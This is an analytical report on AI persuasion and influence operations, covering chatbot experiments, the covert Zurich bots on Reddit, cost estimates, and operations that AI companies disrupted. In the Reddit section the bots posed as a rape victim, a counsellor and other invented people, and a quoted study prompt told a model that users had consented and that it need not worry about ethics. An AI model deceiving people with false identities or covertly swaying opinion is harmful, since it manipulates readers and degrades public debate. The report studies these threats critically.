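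Simulated partisans can also be caricatures. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate tweets about the war in Ukraine from 1 to 5 while playing a left-leaning or right-leaning user. Both personas gave plain tweets an average score of about 3.4. For tweets that used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the right-leaning persona's average was still 3.4, but the left-leaning persona's was 2.4. A model trained on such simulated readers might learn to divide them without having the same effect on real people.

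The story's idea that a single sentence could turn friends into enemies over something they had never thought about remains untested. *Real life sort by controversial*, an informal post about making scissor statements with ChatGPT, reports that one statement "didn't get much sharper" after an hour of refining, but one person's attempt is weak evidence. The measured effects of real hostility are much smaller than those in the story. In Piccardi's experiment, about 11 extra hostile posts a day, on disputes that people already cared about, lowered warmth towards the other party by 2.5 points out of 100 in a week.

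## Do the effects found in experiments survive in everyday online use?

The effects mostly shrink a great deal in everyday use. When researchers had a chatbot argue covertly against its users' views for eight weeks, opinions barely changed, although a single openly persuasive conversation changed opinions a lot. The main contrary evidence is that undisclosed bots on Reddit seemed to change minds several times as often as human commenters did, but this was in a forum where people ask strangers to argue with them.

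### Paid attention

In nearly all experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this enforced exposure in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026). Social media users can scroll past. David Rand, who worked on the election chatbots, likewise says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade people only if they engage with it, and that getting them to do so is hard.

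In the formula for lasting influence, paying participants pushes the share who are attentive close to 100 per cent. It may also inflate the effect on each person, because someone who has agreed to spend nine minutes discussing politics will read a 300-word reply that they would skip on a phone at a bus stop. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that people may see an AI as more neutral when they meet it in a scientific study.

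### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups and let them use a chatbot as they normally would. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

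Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, those shifts would be less than 1 point and 9 points. When the question had only two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

The open conversation's effect of nine points is close to what chatbots achieve in survey experiments. This rules out the explanation that the covert chatbot had little effect because the policy or the participants were unusually hard to move. The covert estimate is less precise than it looks, though. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations, so the true covert effect could be zero or as high as 0.12. Even 0.12 is only a third of the effect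 of one open conversation.

The reason the covert chatbot achieved so little is less clear. The 0.034 effect depends on both how often the policy came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did, and a user who mostly wants recipes gives it few chances to argue. If the topic had come up for only one user in ten, an effect of 0.34 on those users would produce the same average. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their conclusion follows whether the covert arguments were weak or rare.

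The experiment tested a chatbot that people had chosen to use. Such a chatbot has its users' attention and perhaps their trust, which a stranger's account on social media lacks. But a social media bot doesn't have to wait for its subject to come up. It can post in the comments under a story about the lead rule in Miller Park, where people are already arguing about dogs. Posing as a person may help the bot get people to listen, but it probably doesn't make the bot more persuasive once a conversation starts. In the first experiment in Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or admitted to being an AI.

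### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

The closest test of covert bots in live debate took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich replied to posts with comments written by language models, without telling anyone on the forum. They described the experiment in a short write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

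For each post, a model drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best, and a member of the team reviewed it. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their Reddit history. "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

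| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI's success rates were three to six times the human rate. The personalised replies also did better than those of about 99 per cent of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year.

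Personalised and generic replies did about equally well, which fits the weak results for tailoring in survey experiments. If anything, training on successful comments seems to have made the model worse. Training a model to imitate successful persuaders did not help in the large British study of conversations either.

### What a delta measures

A delta may mark a reversal or a small concession. In one example from the write-up, a poster who wants higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects gives a commenter a delta simply for raising factors he had ignored. Nobody asked posters about their views before and after, or checked weeks later whether a new view had lasted. People on this forum have also asked for counter-arguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than people scrolling through the news.

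The comparison with human commenters has further problems. The team randomised which kind of AI reply a post received, but not whether the reply came from a bot or a person. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote one hasty line, while the bots always posted the best of 16 drafts. The bots also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Replying quickly may have helped them too, although the researchers report that adjusting for speed did not change the result. On the other hand, the researchers counted human successes generously, crediting a comment whenever a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it. The bots also ranked high among regular users, which suggests that low-effort human comments do not explain the whole gap.

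Deleted posts may also have skewed the results. The bots replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If posters who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the reported rates are too high. Assuming the three groups were the same size, the remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the deleted posts had produced none, the overall rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or about 7 per cent. That is still more than double the human rate, as long as deletions did not inflate the human rate too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or almost 8 per cent.

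Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not controlling for trolls, other bots or the forum's reward system. Some of the posters who awarded deltas may have been bots.

The bots could also invent life stories, which gave them an advantage unrelated to the quality of their arguments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments after the forum's moderators released them. In 43 per cent, the bot claimed a personal identity or experience, such as a profession, a nationality or a past trauma. About 75 per cent referred to outside sources such as laws or research. Compared with human counter-arguments on the forum, the bots' comments claimed authority more often, were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't examine which comments earned deltas,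 so we don't know how much the false identities helped.

These results may not carry over to most places where a political bot would post. The typical bot comment was 226 words long, about the length of a single message in a survey experiment and too long for most comment threads elsewhere. The forum also requires civility, so the experiment is a poor guide to openly divisive posts, and it included nothing like crude spam.

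### The dispute over the experiment

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the bots had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

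Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, quotes an instruction from the study plan that told a model the users had given informed consent, which they had not, and that it need not worry about ethics. Pursuit reports that the university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values, but that the researchers never sought approval when they switched to personalised ones.

Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company would send the university and the team "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based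 study* adds that the ethics committee planned stricter reviews and that Reddit improved its detection tools. Because of this reaction, another university is unlikely to approve a similar experiment soon, so better evidence on covert bots may have to come from studies with consent or from real operations.

### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

Chen and colleagues give a range of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots (up to $75 in the published version), based on three ways of finding people for the chatbots to talk to.

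| How the team found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey platform | $2.39 | $48 |

Each conversation used only about 5 cents of computing, so nearly all the money went on getting someone to start talking. To get from the middle column to the last one, the team assumed that one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change of opinion:

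cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation ÷ 0.05

For advertising, the team assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 showings and a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points, which is 1 per cent of the effect in its survey experiment, giving a cost of $100 per persuaded voter. The price came from political practitioners who had bought advertising during the 2024 election. Google's figures for the same kind of YouTube advertisement were $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 showings, which would cut the cost to $5 to $16 per persuaded voter. The ranking therefore depends on the price of advertising as well as how well it works.

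Advertising was also easier to expand, because viewers do not have to agree to take part. A month of unskippable YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and win about 21,000 votes, even at 1 per cent of the laboratory effect. At the experts' median guess of 14 per cent, it would win about 294,000. Talking to all of Prolific's active users in the United States, around 110,000 people, would win about 5,500 votes.

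Meta has a far larger audience, but few people responded to the paid advertisement, so showing it to 130 million adults would produce only an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That is about one vote per 2,300 people reached, compared with one per 2,000 on YouTube. A university's name on the advertisement probably raised the response, so even the Meta estimate may be too high.

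If newer models kept the 1.5-fold lead over a campaign video that they had in Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to roughly $32 to $49. However, better arguments don't increase the number of people who start a conversation.

A covert bot has different costs because it enters existing discussions. Its operator does not need to buy advertisements or pay anyone to take part, but does need accounts that the platform does not remove. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that flooding social media might be cheaper than recruiting people to talk to a chatbot.

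### An illustration with a million readers

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a network of bots reaches 1,000,000 people, 0.5 per cent of them get into a conversation with a bot, and each of those 5,000 people moves 10 points on a 0–100 scale. The average shift across everyone reached is then

0.005 × 10 points = 0.05 points

A comment that moved each of the million readers by 0.05 points would produce the same average shift as the 5,000 conversations, even if nobody replied. In survey experiments, one full-length message from an average model moved readers by about 6 points, so the comment would need less than 1 per cent of that effect. For bots in public threads, people who read without replying may therefore matter more than those who argue back. Spam could also match the conversations if a million people really read a pasted slogan and it shifted each of them by 0.05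 points.

The two campaigns could change the same number of votes. Suppose the million people are spread evenly along the scale and vote yes if they are above 50. Each point then holds 10,000 people, so a shift of 0.05 points moves 500 of them above 50. Of the 5,000 people who had a conversation, a tenth started within 10 points below 50, so a 10-point shift also moves 500 people above it.

### The case for scepticism

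Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments. But in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and he thinks changing a view they already hold is harder still. He also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A bot that pretends to be a neighbour is at least partly manipulating people, but it still has to get their attention.

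Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found no sign of them. He describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention and probably do not hold their views very strongly. He reports that when one campaign had a chatbot text voters, only 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those were still engaged an hour or more later. In a million voters, that would be 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 longer exchanges. Campaigns did not always use these texts to persuade, though. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), they also wanted to hear from more voters.

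Tadepalli's argument from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90 per cent of it, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. He reasons that effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing to the Republicans. But AI may only make advertisements cheaper to produce, and an election has no control group. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and nobody could detect an effect of half a point when the polls missed by four.

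### Small effects and hidden ones

One reply to the sceptics is that small effects can matter a great deal in close races. Vargiu and Nai make this point about political advertising, whose realistic effect they put at under one percentage point of the vote. In the illustration, 500 people who switch from no to yes change the margin by 1,000 votes. However, an operator rarely knows in advance which contest will be that close, and a rival's campaign may cancel the gain.

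Another reply is that covert persuasion is hard to observe. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that attempts that seem to fail can still create doubt or influence vulnerable people whom evaluations did not consider. The Reddit bots posted for four months, and the researchers report that no forum user suggested an AI had written the comments. The forum learned about the bots only because the researchers came forward, which a real operator would not do. Election results would also not reveal an operation that made two groups dislike each other without changing anyone's vote.

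Even in a perfect experiment, a simple comparison would need about 4 million people in each group to reliably detect a shift of 0.05 points, if ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The lack of visible effects in 2026 is therefore good evidence against large swings but almost no evidence against small ones. Forty copies of a slogan could also have an effect too small to measure, so this uncertainty does not favour language-model bots.

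## What have influence operations actually done with language models?

Influence operations have mostly used language models to produce more material with fewer people. Operators have used the models to write articles and comments, translate text, and draft progress reports for their bosses. The accounts that post this material usually get little engagement from real people, and the operations that reached the most people did so through news outlets that already had an audience. Investigators know a good deal about what operators produced but very little about whether it changed anyone's mind.

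### One propaganda site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren make a rare comparison of the same operation with and without AI. They studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia that adopted AI tools after it had launched. The site then produced more disinformation and covered a broader range of subjects. In a survey experiment comparing articles from the two periods, the AI-assisted ones were no less persuasive than the earlier ones.

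That is roughly what the experiments with GPT-3's propaganda articles lead us to expect. A model that writes about as well as the staff lets an operator publish more, but doesn't increase the effect on each reader. The extra articles add influence only if they attract extra readers. If 1,000 people visit the site each day and read one article each, doubling the number of articles doesn't change how much they read. A broader range of subjects might bring in new visitors, but a survey can't show whether it does because the researchers supply the articles.

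A before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed at the time, such as a bigger budget or a busier news cycle. This is a bigger problem for the finding about output than for the one about persuasion, because the survey showed readers articles from both periods under the same conditions.

### More posts or better ones?

The two broadest reviews of AI-assisted operations disagree about whether AI has led to more content or better content. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika report, examined nine operations and found that they were producing more content, and faster, but that its quality was still low. The material had poor grammar, stiff artificial newsreaders and profile pictures that still carried the image generator's watermark. CopyCop, a Russian network, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and some of its articles still contained instructions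 to the language model. A Chinese network called Falsos Amigos republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN on 11 websites that hid their source, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

These mistakes make sense under the cost formula from the January 2023 forecast. Checking drafts is the main cost of using a cheap model. An operator who skips it avoids nearly all of that cost but publishes the unusable drafts along with the rest. CopyCop's stray instructions suggest that its operators accepted this trade-off.

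Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that researchers had largely overstated how convincing AI would make influence operations. The forecast that campaigns would become larger and cheaper has been more accurate.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes nearly the opposite trend on X. The company, which sells this kind of analysis, trained machine-learning models to find accounts that share pro-Russia or pro-China content and either post automatically or misrepresent who runs them. It found between 5,000 and 11,000 accounts of each kind active in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Over that period, the accounts halved their posting. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russia accounts and doubled among pro-China ones. The median number of languages used by pro-Russia accounts rose from two to six, and more of these accounts stopped posting for a long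 stretch each day, as people do when they sleep.

Two Six infers much of AI's role in these changes. Some of the images are plainly AI-generated, and the extra languages probably come from machine translation. But operators could also have posted less because they had less money or because X had become better at catching accounts that post often.

The two reviews may both be right, since they cover different things. Graphika looked at named operations on many platforms, including websites and video channels, where a model can produce each additional page with almost no extra work. Two Six looked only at X, and only at accounts that lasted. It left out short-lived accounts made to spread one story, which are the ones most likely to behave like spam. It also left out accounts that post about another country's politics without ever mentioning China, Russia or Ukraine. This second exclusion matters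 a lot for polarising content, because an account like the Internet Research Agency's "Blacktivist" page, which posted to Americans about America, could easily fall outside the study.

The reviews agree that the operations drew little engagement. Graphika found that they had limited ability to reach real audiences, and Two Six found that most accounts got no traction. Shadow Play, a group of pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views on more than 4,500 videos, or about 27,000 each, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged that it had failed to gain organic engagement. OpenAI (2025) counted about 5,100 views per YouTube video for Stop News, a Russian operation that used an AI newsreader, and found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or cited them in the media. The operation's main X account had 172 followers.

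### What is one well-followed account worth?

The typical account in Two Six's data received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, though, the company also found about 15 pro-Russia accounts with tens of thousands of followers, and these averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post. Taking one engagement per 25 posts for a typical account and 20 per post for a popular one gives

100,000 typical posts ÷ 25 = 4,000 engagements

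200 popular posts × 20 = 4,000 engagements

One post from a popular account therefore earned as much as 500 typical posts combined, though the two ranges allow for anything from 51 (17 × 3) to 1,100 (22 × 50).

The number of followers could explain all of the apparent advantage of careful accounts over spam. Suppose a typical account has 80 followers and a popular one has 40,000 (both numbers are invented). The typical account's 0.04 engagements per post and the popular account's 20 would then both equal 0.05 per cent of followers. The popular account's posts would be no more engaging than the typical account's, but would appear in front of 500 times as many people.

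The accounts also did different jobs. In 2026, 72 per cent of the popular accounts' posts contained original content, compared with 10 per cent across all the accounts. On X, a like on a simple repost goes to the original post, so an account that mostly reposts will get few likes however well its operator writes. Some of the popular accounts' likes and shares also came from the rest of the network, which was used partly to repost them. When Two Six's models flagged an account, they were right about 86 per cent of the time. If that rate holds for the popular accounts, about two of the 15 may have been genuine pro-Russian users.

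Even if every like came from a real person, most could have come from people who already agreed. A better test would compare fluent posts with repetitive ones from accounts of the same size, then ask readers what they thought about the subject.

### The same story in opposite directions

AI companies see a different part of an operation. They can read what operators ask their models for, often before anything appears online, but they can't see what happens to the material once it leaves their systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which had used its Claude models.

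Anthropic traced one influence operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency ran about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 fake accounts that commented on the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency used Claude to rewrite real news stories, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences or adding a political angle to a story that had none.

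The Internet Research Agency had also written for opposing audiences, but it paid people to do it. With a language model, the second version of an article costs almost nothing. LKM may also have had a different motive. Anthropic thinks it took whichever side a customer was paying for, so LKM might have added to political division without caring whether it did. But the articles could only divide people if each version reached its intended readers, and there is little evidence of that. Most drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, with no sign that it had spread beyond its own sites and accounts.

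Some of the 8,913 articles may not have been meant to persuade anyone. Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, partly because the sites published almost identical articles about it within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. But only 318 articles, under 4 per cent of the total, focused on Congo. Many of the others could have been meant to make the sites look like real newsrooms and rank higher in search results, much as the Internet Research Agency's staff wrote posts about cakes.

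### A platform for Malaysian elections

According to Anthropic, the other commercial operation came from BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The company sold access to a platform, built with Claude, that primarily targeted Malaysia. It combined about 1,000 fake X accounts with an invented news site and a system for profiling voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The profiles focused on race, religion and royalty, which Anthropic describes as the country's most sensitive dividing lines. Users of the platform also produced dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

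This operation had the census data, tailored messages and language model of the sophisticated polarising campaign that people worry about, but part of its platform simply generated artificial views, as crude bots have always done. Customers could set how many views a post should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one senior official, but nobody has checked those numbers, and the company has an incentive to show its customers large ones. Anthropic found no evidence that real communities had picked up the material and put this operation in Category Two as well.

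Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations.

| Audience | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Main outlets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | An unidentified local operator | Fake accounts on one platform | One |
| Six continents | LKM Company | Invented news sites and X accounts | Two |
| Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | Fake X accounts and an invented news site | Two |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to an exiled opposition group | The group's own media and social accounts | Two |
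| Rural Bangladesh | One person in Gaibandha District | Videos on several platforms | Three |
| Iran and other countries | Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Iranian and foreign platforms | Three |
| Audiences for the Sudan conflict, including the UN | A person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 social media accounts and a front charity | Three |
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

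The rated operations are not a fair sample of what language models can do for an operator. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and stopped several operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach. Some ratings also look too high. The operator in Bangladesh produced at least 300 false stories meant for supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them. That sounds more like Category Two by Nimmo's definition.

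The Kenyan case most resembled spam. One operator had Claude write posts in batches of 50, praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and asked for the posts to sound spontaneous. The operator used the same routine to promote shops. Anthropic concluded that the political posts reached no real people.

### Covert conversations with real contacts

The strongest experimental results for AI persuasion come from conversations. One of Anthropic's cases involved conversations with people who, as far as the company knows, didn't know that an AI was helping to write the messages. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. The operators copied a real activist's Telegram account, had Claude imitate his style from about 8,400 of his posts, and used it to talk politics with his contacts. The impersonation accounts also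 sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

The contacts already knew the activist, so the operators did not have to win their attention as an ordinary bot would, and people presumably trust a friend's message more than a stranger's. The case is therefore little evidence of whether an unknown account in a comment thread could do as well. The Breakout Scale also measures this kind of personal persuasion poorly. Anthropic did not measure anyone's opinions, and it could not confirm how much authentic engagement the group's other accounts had drawn.

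### Comments in bulk

Several operations in OpenAI's reports used a capable model to write something close to spam. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first group's users seem to have worked for a private company with provincial-government clients. Posing as Americans, they posted short comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Two months later, X attributed the same argument to a Chinese bot farm. One user in the second group called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform. Users in this group often asked ChatGPT for a set number of colloquial comments with a short character limit.

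Most of the posts drew little or no engagement, and OpenAI gave the activity a low rating, Category One. OpenAI had some reason to make the campaign sound important, because the company relies on data centres and the second group's network had spread false claims about ChatGPT. That makes its low rating more believable.

These operators had access to a model that could sustain a long argument, but they used it to write one-line comments, which give readers little reason to change sides, however fresh the wording. The results therefore reflect how these operators chose to use the technology more than the most it could achieve.

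OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate effort, in which users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts and replies promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claimed to be in Israel. Its website published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the institute did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership with it.

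The model wrote the advertisements for the institute, which seemed authoritative because of stolen scholarship. Typical posts received few views, but Telegram channels connected with the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

### Borrowing an audience

Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media, which already had an audience, distributed the material, including on radio and television. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily pro-Russia and anti-France content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner Group had created. The operator also used the model for office work, such as contracts that required staff to be loyal to the president and to Russia. In the ninth operation, which Anthropic did not rate, people used Claude to help produce material for Russian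 outlets including RT, RIA Novosti and branches of Sputnik. The individual items Anthropic could match ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to scripts that went out on air.

The station and the broadcasters would have had their audiences without a language model. Claude made the staff more productive, but Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output had involved Claude, so the outlets' reach is a poor measure of the writing's value.

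OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that comes closer to a comparison, because the same people tried two methods. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that nearly 100 articles appeared across about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

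The writer and the model were the same in both cases, so the difference in reach probably came from how the text was distributed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a full article can do things that a comment can't, and an outlet with 2 million followers may have shown the article to only a few thousand of them. When OpenAI checked the campaigns that the operators had described, it also found that stories planted in established media had a wider reach, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

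In the report's other case, Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and employed local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, higher than any it had disrupted before, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but they used it mainly to write reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. Much of what the centre published was research by its unsuspecting employees.

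The Category Five rating seems to be due mostly to forged documents, hired researchers and a respectable front, all methods that long predate ChatGPT. In a comment quoted by Antoniuk, OpenAI said the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

The operators' internal reports are an unusual but biased source of evidence. According to NPR, the operators told their superiors that false stories had reached news outlets and that a member of the European Parliament had responded. People who have to justify a budget tend to count every mention as a success, so OpenAI was right to check these claims itself.

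### Accounts run by agents

AI companies can monitor only people who use their own systems, so they cannot see operators who download a model and run it themselves. Four of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concerned covert influence operations. One involved a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning what they called "cyber special operations". OpenAI later said that the strategy for these operations emphasised Chinese models that operators could run on their own computers.

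Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, suggest it used AI, including a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to analyse people's social media profiles and create artificial personas. The news site Defense One (2025) reports that an institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010 and that the company has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. There is no public confirmation that the government directly controls it. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) discusses GoLaxy among the for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad.

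Leaked documents can show what a company planned or hoped to sell, which may be far more than it could actually do. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a large, sophisticated AI-run campaign like those the documents described.

Ten months later, *The New York Times* published an investigation into networks that at least had the scale and the automation. They used AI agents, which are systems that can operate software and complete a series of tasks without a new instruction at every step. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), the agents ran thousands of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. US intelligence agencies and outside experts traced the activity to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. American officials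 said it was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating their messages.

One of the firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The investigation found that IntelEye had run about 1,000 AI-powered accounts before the Israeli elections, some supporting Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the newspaper that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not been very successful at boosting engagement.

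Posting on both sides could have been an attempt to stir up argument or a test of whether agents can play different roles, and the public facts do not settle which. Sellek has an obvious interest in playing down the results, but investigators also found poor engagement in most of the other operations.

Agents change the cost of a campaign more clearly than its effect. The Internet Research Agency needed hundreds of staff, while an operator with agents may need only a few people to supervise thousands of accounts. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that agents could also blend in and look more like human users. That could help an account survive long enough to find followers. But an agent with no followers, like a crude bot, has little or no audience. The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation does not include any measurements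 of opinion.

### Production, persuasion and power

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says that questions remain about whether the campaigns influence public opinion. The three terms in her title are useful for sorting the evidence by what an operation makes (production), whether it changes minds (persuasion), and whether it changes what governments and other institutions do (a reasonable reading of power).

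Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, another *New York Times* investigation found hundreds of AI-generated "influencers" on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, made to look like everyday supporters. Alethea, which contributed to the investigation and sells services against such threats, describes the accounts as cheap to produce and hard to flag. The investigation is evidence that such accounts were produced, but Tadepalli, who looked at the results afterwards, found no evidence of persuasion.

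An influence operation can have an effect without persuading the public. Antoniuk reports that at least some of the Russian operation's false claims in Latin America spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Officials had to spend time responding whether or not many people believed the claims.

The operation that Anthropic linked to the United Arab Emirates targeted an even smaller audience. Its operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses to the conflict in Sudan, with no mention of the Emirates. Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. Its summary of trends refers to testimony delivered in a live session, but its account of the case says the company could not confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience. Any effect would have been on the diplomats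 in the room, so a survey of voters or a count of likes would not have measured it.

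## Can readers, platforms and AI companies recognise these bots?

A single post is usually not enough to identify a language-model bot. Readers in recent experiments did little better than chance, and detection software that recognises a model's default style can fail once someone has trained the model on real tweets. Platforms do better when they compare many accounts over time, but mainly against campaigns that post a lot.

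### Old and new giveaways

Language models remove the copied text that used to give spam away, and they write good English. An operator can also program the accounts to stop posting at night. Clumsy English may now even suggest a human author, since many people write in a second language.

Tweets written by language models have their own telltale features. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) compared 11,000 human tweets on eleven controversial topics, such as abortion and Brexit, with tweets that language models wrote on the same topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people did, rarely tagged other users and used more emojis. In a random pair of one GPT-4o tweet and one human tweet, the chance that GPT-4o's has more emojis is 92 percentage points higher than the chance that it has fewer.

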